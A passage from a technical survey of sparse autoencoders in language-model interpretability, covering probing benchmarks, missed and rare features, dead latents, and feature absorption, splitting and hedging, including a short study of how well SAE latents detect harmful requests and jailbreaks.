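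For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this first with only the five baseline methods, then with the SAE classifiers added. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE classifier had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also did not help when training examples were few or one class was rare. When some labels were deliberately wrong, the SAE classifier did worse on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

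SAE classifiers gained less from using every token in the text than a first comparison suggested. On a random sample of the tasks, they won 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6% when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. But the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, the SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

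These results do not give a miss rate, because an SAE classifier with an AUC of 0.97 scores below a probe with 0.98 but detects the concept almost as well. The scores of single latents are more useful for counting misses. The table shows some of the best latents from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, along with the descriptions a language model wrote from their activating examples.

| Task | Test AUC | Description of the latent |
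|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, especially living rooms |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| Historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to women |
| Person is an actor | 0.830 | Well-known actors |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and authors |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
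| News topic (three tasks) | 0.988–0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

At an AUC cut-off of 0.95, basketball, male figures and actors would count as misses, although each has a latent with an obviously related description. The three news topics would wrongly count as found. The same latent ranked first for all three and for a task about whether a text is short, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was tracking text length. The Italy latent does fire on Italian subjects, but its automatic description is wrong, so someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

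Whether the SAE appeared to have a latent for "living room" depended on the language of the test sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French, the latent's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. To check that a latent represents the idea of a living room rather than the English phrase, a researcher needs test examples from outside the training distribution.

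The number of latents in the SAE made almost no difference to average performance on these tasks, while SAEs with a higher L0 did better. In the completeness test, by contrast, larger dictionaries covered more concepts. The results probably differ because the two tests cover different concepts. Many of the 113 tasks concern common subjects such as sentiment, news topics and professions, for which even a small dictionary has relevant latents. Some of the extra latents in a large dictionary represent rarer concepts, which these tasks hardly test.

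Better reconstruction did not clearly help either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did only slightly better, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on probing tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

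Smith and colleagues studied a single concept in more depth by trying to detect whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had a harmful purpose. The harmful training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into complying. The harmless ones included requests that contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. A separate test set of 3,850 examples used different sources, jailbreaks and disguises, so a classifier that had learned superficial patterns from the training data would do badly on it.

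A linear probe on the raw activations of layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the separate test set. No single latent from the original SAEs came close, even on the training data. In the team's results, groups of five or more latents closed most of the gap to the probe, though its summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training data. But on the new jailbreaks, these groups did clearly worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

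The SAEs might have missed features because they had seen too little chat. Google DeepMind had originally trained them on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations. This closed about half of the gap, which means some of the misses came from the choice of training data. The team also tried variations on the extra training, including one that reset some latents so that they could learn new directions, but these made no clear difference.

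Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Their AUC was less than 0.002 lower than that of probes on the raw activations for data like the training set, but 0.048 lower for the new jailbreaks. Since the original probe had an AUC of 0.999, this implies an AUC of about 0.95, which would raise the probability of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar inputs, so a test limited to familiar ones would have shown almost no loss. With the further-trained SAEs, the AUC on the new jailbreaks was still 0.039 lower.

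The cause is unclear. The dictionary may lack directions for part of the concept, or its latents may represent the concept's components imprecisely. Alternatively, the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe may combine many features. In that case, the lack of a matching latent would not be an SAE failure. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

The SAE also helped produce the probe's good result. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents responded to question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed this and other format differences before the final comparison; otherwise, the probe might have learned the same shortcuts. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and several negative results from other groups, but it kept SAEs as a tool for this kind of exploration.

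### Objections to probes and concept lists

Errors in a data set's labels can be miscounted as SAE misses. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, the best latent had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences such as "He will can go", which the data set labeled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their votes disagreed with 25% of the labels. The models may have been wrong in some cases, but on the disputed sentences the latent matched their votes much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

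A more basic objection is that a probe may detect information the model never uses, since activations contain much that follows from the input without affecting the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a useful predictor need not correspond to a variable in the model's own computation. A standard SAE tries to reconstruct the whole activation, whether or not the model uses all of it. A concept that a probe can detect but the latents don't capture is therefore still a gap in the SAE's description of the activation, though not necessarily in an account of how the model reaches its answers.

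For the second kind of claim, the researcher can keep only the concepts whose directions change the model's output when edited. This filter can also make errors, such as keeping a concept that the model doesn't use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction that combines two components, one that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along this direction changes the answer through a route that the model was not using. The filter can also drop a feature that the model does use, because removing it may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

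Reporting the miss rate for small groups of latents as well as for single latents is useful because, as Templeton and colleagues point out about their own test, a concept spread over several latents is not really missing. The single-latent rate still matters, though. Finding the right group takes labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train a probe on the raw activations, which usually works better. SAEs are particularly attractive because they might reveal features nobody thought to label, and a concept scattered over five latents with unrelated descriptions is nearly as hard to discover this way as one that is absent.

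The hardest problem to fix is that people write the lists of concepts used to measure misses. A miss rate of 20% applies only to concepts that someone could name and illustrate with examples, and the model's other features may be missed more or less often. Longer lists and lists from different sources still include only concepts people can think of. Comparing two dictionaries doesn't require a list.

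### Comparison with a larger dictionary

A larger SAE trained on the same activations has latents that the smaller one lacks, but many of them may only divide up what the smaller one already covers. To distinguish these from latents that capture something new, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call stitching (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

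The arithmetic for a single input shows why it works. Let $e = h - \hat h$ be the smaller SAE's residual, and let the inserted latent have direction $d$, of length one, and strength $z$. Ignoring a small adjustment to the bias term, the squared error changes by

$$\|e - z\,d\|_2^2 - \|e\|_2^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(e \cdot d)$$

If the smaller SAE already reconstructs everything along $d$, then $e \cdot d$ is zero and inserting the latent adds $z^2$ to the error, because the reconstruction now includes that component twice. If it reconstructs nothing along $d$ and the latent's strength is accurate, then $e \cdot d$ equals $z$ and the error falls by $z^2$. The error falls only when $e \cdot d > z/2$, meaning the smaller SAE left out more than half of the latent's contribution. Averaging the change over many inputs gives the latent's overall effect.

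Leask and colleagues applied this to SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The effect depended largely on the cosine similarity between the inserted latent and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7, which they called novel latents, tended to lower the error, while those above it, which they called reconstruction latents, tended to raise it. This threshold is a rule of thumb for one set of SAEs, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

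Leask and colleagues compared an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43%) had no match in the smaller one with a similarity above 0.7. Between SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents lacked such a match, so variation between training runs explains little of the 43%. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so these latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

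One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3. Both SAEs reconstruct activations less well when this latent is active, but the smaller SAE's average squared error rises more, from 2.70 to 3.29, compared with 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one. The average over all 657 latents shows the same pattern. The smaller SAE was therefore not representing these inputs equally well with other latents.

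For the remaining latents, Leask and colleagues replaced each group of similar latents in the smaller SAE with its counterparts in the larger one. These swaps usually reduced the number of latents active on each input, as expected if the larger SAE described the same information with more specific latents. Counting every new latent in a larger SAE as a feature the smaller one missed would therefore overstate the number of misses.

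The smallest SAE in this comparison had only as many latents as the activation has dimensions, so it was certain to have too few directions. But larger SAEs missed information too. The same procedure also found novel latents in a comparison of Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In GPT-2 Small, the error still fell by 6% between 49,152 latents and the largest size, 98,304.

Stitching can reveal only features that the smaller SAE misses and the larger one captures. A fall in error does not prove that an inserted latent corresponds to one of the model's features. Some of the improvement comes from each insertion letting the smaller SAE use more active latents per input. The larger dictionary is also not always better for finding a given concept. On eight probing tasks, Leask and colleagues found no consistent relation between dictionary size and the accuracy of the best single latent.

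## Why rare features get no latent

An SAE's training loss is an average over its training tokens, so a feature affects the loss in proportion to how often it fires. A latent for a rare feature therefore lowers the loss very little, and training may not produce one even if the network represents the feature clearly.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$, always with strength $a$, in a direction that no existing latent covers. Each time it fires, it adds $a^2$ to the squared error. A latent that matched it perfectly would remove that error, so the most it could take off the mean squared error is

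$$\Delta_{\max} = p\,a^2$$

The actual gain is usually smaller than $p\,a^2$. With an L1 penalty, the latent's best strength is $a-\lambda/2$, and the total loss falls by only $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$, or not at all if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. In a TopK SAE, the new latent takes one of the $k$ places, so the gain shrinks by whatever the displaced latent was contributing. If other latents already reconstruct 60% of the feature's squared length, only 40% of $p\,a^2$ is left to gain.

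Suppose a feature has strength $a = 10$, so $a^2 = 100$, and fires once per million tokens. Giving it a latent reduces the average squared reconstruction error by at most $10^{-6} \times 100 = 0.0001$. Now suppose another feature of the same strength fires on 1% of tokens and already has a latent. If a second latent would explain another 2% of its squared length, adding it reduces the error by $0.01 \times 0.02 \times 100 = 0.02$, which is 200 times as much. To match that reduction, the rare feature would have to fire once per 5,000 tokens or have a strength of about 141. This calculation doesn't depend on how much the rare feature matters to the model's output.

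Rare features are also slow to learn. A latent's direction changes only on inputs where the latent fires, and 100 million tokens contain only about 100 examples of a one-in-a-million feature. Vafaii and colleagues show that this slows dictionary learning under ordinary gradients. They prove that their update rule, which rescales the gradient to compensate, gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. Longer training can also help, but it does not change which dictionary has the lowest loss.

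### Competition for latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Neither is quite true, as they acknowledge, but together these assumptions reduce the expected loss to

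$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is its number of latents, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. If every feature is a single direction with the same strength, one latent is enough for each, and the best solution gives latents to the $N$ most common features. A larger dictionary then simply reaches further down the list.

Some features need more than one direction. A network might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such curved sets feature manifolds. Two dimensions can describe a circle exactly, but when the researchers trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. A common manifold can therefore take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

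How much this matters depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that a feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to $N$, the number of latents in the dictionary. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many features. They also simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, in which only the most common feature was a manifold. An SAE with 100 million latents covered 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

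Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their tests on the surfaces of some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the feature's strength varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this second case more realistic and the best argument that manifolds are harmless.

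They also looked at Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Latent frequency fell with rank as a power law, with an exponent of 0.74 in one SAE and 0.57 in another, which they took to mean that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and manifolds do not cause the problem when $\alpha$ is negative. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable measure of feature frequencies, since splitting a manifold among many latents would make latent frequency fall more slowly with rank.

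The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle the question either. In the model with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the frequency of the rarest covered feature falls as $N^{-(1+m)}$, where $m$ is the smaller of the two. Templeton and colleagues' threshold fell roughly as $1/N$, so $m$ must be close to zero, but that could mean a small $\alpha$, which is harmless, or a small $\beta$, which may not be.

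These frequencies all depend on the SAE's training data, which the researcher can change. If specialised text made the one-in-a-million feature 1,000 times as common, its latent would be worth up to 0.1, five times as much as the 2% improvement in the example. Latents for features that are common only in ordinary text would be worth less, because those features would become rarer.

### Dead latents

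While rare features go without latents, many latents may never fire at all. Write $e = h - \hat h$ for the reconstruction error on one input and $u_i$ for latent $i$'s value before the function $\sigma$. The gradients of the squared error for the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and encoder weights $w_i$ are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e\cdot d_i)\,\sigma'(u_i)\,h$$

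When a ReLU latent is off, both $z_i$ and $\sigma'(u_i)$ are zero, so neither its encoder nor its decoder weights change. The same is true of a latent that TopK does not select. A latent that is off on every input therefore gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, even if a little training might make its direction useful.

In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs trained on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B without any measure to prevent dead latents had 61%, 83% and 78% dead latents. Allowing more latents to be active per input leaves fewer dead. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings had an average of 2,713 dead latents with 64 active per input and 374 with 256 active.

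Resampling restarts dead latents during training, usually by pointing them at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, but it does not favour rare features. If the researcher draws inputs in proportion to their squared error, a feature's chance of supplying the new direction again depends on $p\,a^2$. Resampling can even overwrite a good latent. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it was selected on none of the last 10 million activations. By that rule, even a perfect latent for a very rare feature can count as dead.

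The more common remedy is an auxiliary loss. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains, it asks the dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat e\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat e$ is a reconstruction from the dead latents with the largest encoder values. The auxiliary loss gives these latents a gradient without directly changing the main reconstruction. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 latents active, and in *Size Doesn't Matter* it brought the share of dead latents close to zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if the auxiliary loss also uses a ReLU, dead latents with negative encoder values still get no gradient. The paper replaces the ReLU with a function that has a small slope for negative values, which restored the gradient in a check on artificial data.

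The number of live latents measures usable capacity but doesn't show which features occupy it, so keeping latents alive doesn't ensure that a rare feature gets one. The auxiliary loss is also an average squared error, so the unexplained 2% of the common feature still counts 200 times as much as the whole of the rare one. With the auxiliary loss, two SAE designs in *Size Doesn't Matter* kept at least 99% of their latents alive and had almost equal explained variance, but one did 14.6% better on sparse probing.

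### Assigning firing frequencies in advance

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) controls how often latents fire instead of letting the loss determine it. In its experiments with planted features, latents reliably learned a feature when their firing frequency was within a band around the feature's own frequency. The band was narrower when there were more features per dimension.

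The Group Bias Adaptation method divides the latents into groups, ten by default, and gives each group a target frequency. The targets form a geometric sequence, for example from 50% of inputs down to 0.1%. Gradient descent trains the weights but not the encoder biases. Instead, the algorithm counts at regular intervals how often each latent has fired, then lowers the bias of latents that have fired more often than their target and raises the bias of those that have hardly fired at all. The target therefore works mainly as a ceiling, and a latent in the 10% group can fire on 1% of inputs without correction.

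Chen and colleagues tested this on the data that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, which has 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs contained 3 features and half contained 20, and every SAE had 8,192 latents. The table gives the share of features with a latent above each cosine threshold.

| | Cosine ≥ 0.8 | Cosine ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK keeping 20 latents per input | 100% | 98.4% |
| TopK keeping 30 latents per input | 98.4% | 24.2% |
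| TopK keeping 50 latents per input | 94.5% | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets from 50% to 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets from 1% to 0.1% | 38.3% | 3.9% |

Rarity does not explain the TopK results, because every feature fired on about 9% of inputs. TopK failed at the stricter threshold when $k$ was larger than the number of features on any input. Most features still had a latent above 0.8, so the directions were often imprecise rather than absent. However, in so few dimensions, a latent halfway between two neighbouring features can also pass 0.8. The last row shows that the method depends on the target frequency. A latent held to 1% of inputs can fire on at most about a ninth of the inputs that contain a given feature. Nobody knows the frequencies of a language model's features, so Chen and colleagues recommend a wide range of targets, starting at 50%.

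Another experiment tested rarity more directly by making half of the planted features rarer than the other half. The grouped method recovered clearly more features than a single-target version once the rare features fired less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones. This imbalance is mild compared with language, where frequencies differ by factors of thousands or millions. On Gemma-2-2B, the grouped method kept 97% of latents alive, against 71 to 92% for six other designs, but its sparse-probing accuracy was 0.956, slightly below the others' 0.957 to 0.959.

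In its present form, the method probably can't learn a feature that appears in one input in a million. The lowest frequency Chen and colleagues target is one input in 10,000, and when they tried to go lower or put more latents in the low-frequency groups, over half of the latents could die. They blame limited batch sizes. In one of their settings, the algorithm adjusts the biases every 25,600 inputs (50 batches of 512), so a one-in-a-million feature would appear in only about one interval in 39. In the others, its latent would look dead, and the algorithm would raise its bias until it fired on something else.

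### Recognising the cause and choosing a remedy

The best test is to take concepts that a probe can detect and plot the share that have a matching latent against how often the concepts appear in the SAE's training data. If rarity is the cause, the share drops steeply below some frequency, and that frequency is lower in an SAE with more live latents. If common concepts lack a latent about as often as rare ones, merging or absorption is a more likely explanation.

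*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to labelled attributes in photographs of birds. For "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved showed the attribute. The paper attributes the lack of a dedicated latent to how few photographs in the data set showed purple underparts.

Plotting how often each latent fires helps the researcher choose a remedy. The sample must be large enough to contain the missing concept many times, or latents that fire rarely will look dead. If many latents are truly dead, the SAE has unused capacity, which the researcher should put to use before adding more latents.

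Adding latents is more likely to help than changing the training data if few latents are dead, the rarest live ones still fire more often than the missing concept appears, and the data contains plenty of examples of the concept. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept ten times rarer than the current threshold needs about ten times as many live latents. If the concept is thousands of times rarer, or the data contains only a handful of examples, changing the data is more practical.

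Wider SAEs are also not always better. When Vafaii and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents, the standard SAEs largely stopped improving at concept detection and selective editing, while their own model continued to improve. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0. Larger dictionaries also produce more accidental matches, a risk raised in the bird study, so an apparent gain in coverage needs to be confirmed on new examples.

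Before training a much larger SAE, a researcher can test whether rarity explains a missing latent by retraining an SAE of the same size on data with many more examples of the concept. If a matching latent appears and also fires on the concept in ordinary text, the concept was probably too rare in the original training data. If no matching latent appears even when the concept is common, adding more latents is unlikely to help.

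## Features that are merged, absorbed or split

Sparse autoencoders can also miss common features, as they miss the S feature on the word "short". This happens because latents that mix or split co-occurring features can give a lower loss than latents that match them one to one.

### An example with three directions

Let $g_1 = (1,0)$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S". Let $g_2 = (0,1)$ be the direction of a specific feature, such as "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the general one. Let $g_3 = (g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ be their normalised sum. An input with both features has the activation

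$$g_1 + g_2 = \sqrt2\,g_3$$

When both features are present, separate latents for $g_1$ and $g_2$ each fire with strength 1 and together add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single latent for $g_3$ rebuilds the activation equally well by firing with strength 1.41, which adds only 1.41. On inputs with only the general feature, the $g_1$ latent fires as before. A dictionary of $g_1$ and $g_3$ therefore has a lower loss than the correct dictionary of $g_1$ and $g_2$. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the $k$ active latents for another feature.

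The general latent now falls silent whenever the specific feature is present. Apart from the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty always causes, the residual is zero, so nothing in the residual shows the miss. (The example also violates the irrepresentable condition, a classical requirement for L1 methods to select the right directions, and greedy selection would pick $g_3$ first as well.)

Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls all the way along a path from the correct dictionary to the merged one. Let the specific latent point along $g_2 + \delta g_1$, and let the general latent fire with strength $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Their proof leaves the merged direction at its natural length, which makes the penalty on these inputs $2-\delta$. If every direction has length one, the penalty is

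$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent would therefore move even a correct dictionary towards absorption.

However, $g_3$ may be the network's real feature. If $g_2$ never occurs without $g_1$, the activations alone are not enough to determine this, and the evidence has to come from how the network uses the directions.

### Absorption in the first-letter task

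The first-letter experiments provide such evidence. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model has to give. The output metric is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters.

Latent 1085, the one for "short", has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using this latent's S component to spell the word.

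To measure how often absorption happens, they first found the main latent or latents for each letter. They then collected the words on which all of these latents were inactive but the probe correctly identified the letter, and estimated how much zeroing each active latent would change the output metric. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as having that letter.

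Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and others trained for the study on two smaller models. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity, and varied widely between letters.

These rates probably understate the problem, because the measure excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. In an experiment with artificial features, the general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When both were present and the general feature was slightly weaker than usual, the latent didn't fire at all. Such a latent fails on weak examples even though it looks reliable on strong ones. The general latent can also fire less when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature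 occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 on examples with both.

The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer. Later work mostly uses the version in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version uses each latent's contribution to the probe direction instead of zeroing the latent. This version works at any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the latent supplies.

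### Splitting

A general feature can also split into more specific ones, leaving no latent for the general feature. One SAE has a latent for words that begin with lowercase l and another for words that begin with capital L, but no single latent for both. Chanin and colleagues detect such a split by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and checking whether the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08.

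This split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. Splitting does more harm when there are many pieces and their descriptions do not mention the general feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of these latents then contains some of the punctuation direction. In terms of the three directions, if $g_1$ always occurs with some specific feature and every specific latent has absorbed $g_1$, the general latent never fires.

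Features with no hierarchy between them can combine in a similar way. Representing a red triangle with a single "red triangle" latent activates one latent instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle", but the dictionary then needs a latent for each combination of colour and shape.

### Hedging when the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, that latent can mix the features instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the specific one on a fifth of those. Ideally, the latent would have represented only the general feature, but it also contained the specific one, with about a quarter of the weight.

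The squared error accounts for this. Take a latent without biases that uses the same direction $d$ to read and to write. Its error is lowest when $\mathbb{E}[(d\cdot h)^2]$ is highest, so the best $d$ is the leading eigenvector of

$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

That eigenvector is proportional to $g_1 + 0.24\,g_2$, close to what training produced. Mixing lowers the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty would not prevent mixing, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one and mixing does not make the latent fire more often.

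Hedging can occur without a hierarchy between the features. A latent mixes features that tend to occur together, and it mixes features that tend to exclude each other with a negative sign. When the two features fired independently, the latent did not mix them.

To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. One new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along this new direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces such links.

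In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, the old directions always shifted more along the new latents than along random directions, and the shift was much larger in small SAEs. Both results are weaker evidence than they look. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two training runs may differ mostly along directions that real latents also tend to point in. Adding 64 latents also enlarges the smallest SAE by half but the largest by only 0.1%, so some of the decline with size comes from the test's design.

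### The wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still hedge if too few of them may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 perpendicular features with correlated firing, about 11 of them active per input, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents. The SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 11, but every latent was a mixture of features at an L0 of 5. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were not.

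They then built an SAE from the true directions and set its L0 to 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. They prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting point. The common practice of choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 would therefore rule out the correct dictionary.

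Starting training with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features. Starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many of them wrong, so a researcher who adjusts L0 during training should start high and lower it.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several values and comparing the average overlap between their $n$ latent directions,

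$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

since latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range above them. There may be no single right value. Some latents in a Gemma-2-2B SAE seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. In the first-letter task, latents for rare letters such as Z worked best at the lowest L0, and many others worked best at around 30 to 50, far below 200.

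The right L0 is not enough either. Three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested had the right L0 and still failed. The planted features in their tests overlapped heavily, unlike those in the 50-feature experiment, which did not overlap at all.

### Which failures the objective itself rewards

Some of these failures might come from limited data or imperfect optimisation. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets both aside and analyses the population objective, the average loss over the whole distribution of activations. In its model, the value of a direction depends on how much of the remaining residual projects onto it above a sparsity threshold. For the L1 loss, if $r$ is what the existing latents leave over, a new latent with direction $d$ lowers the loss by

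$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; d\cdot r - \lambda/2)^2\big]$$

This kind of objective causes features to merge and split because a mixed or narrow direction can score higher than a feature's own direction. More data or a better optimiser would not prevent this. Absorption occurs because directions are selected in sequence, and each selected direction changes the residual and therefore the value of the remaining directions. The same process causes differences between training runs.

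The order in which training adds latents can determine whether absorption occurs. Suppose training adds one latent at a time, choosing among $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, with a negligible threshold. If the specific feature is present on more than a third of the general feature's inputs, training adds $g_3$ first. This leaves no residual on inputs with both features, so the next latent is $g_1$ and the dictionary has absorption. If the specific feature is rarer, training adds $g_1$ first. The residual on inputs with both features is then $g_2$, and the dictionary is correct.

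This is compatible with the proof that the L1 loss favours absorption however rare the specific feature is, because the proof compares complete dictionaries, while the sequential analysis keeps the earlier choices fixed. An SAE that trains all its latents together could still develop absorption after a correct start.

The ICML paper also shows that a latent can recover a feature's direction without recovering its firing pattern, or the reverse. After absorption, the general latent has exactly the right direction but fires on too few inputs. The merged latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain the specific feature, but its cosine with that feature is only 0.71. A cosine threshold of 0.8 would therefore count the general feature as found and the specific one as missed, even though the general latent is the one that fails to fire on some of its feature's inputs. Direction and firing pattern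 coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event a latent responds to. Even then, the encoder cannot reproduce every firing rule, because it has only one weighted sum and one ReLU per latent.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first $m$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\,\|h-\hat h_m\|_2^2 + \dots$$

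The standard version sets every weight $\beta_m$ to one. Suppose the innermost level contains only the general latent. On an input with both features, that level's squared error is 2 if the general latent is silent and 1 if it fires. Merging the features reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so the general latent keeps firing unless $\lambda$ is large.

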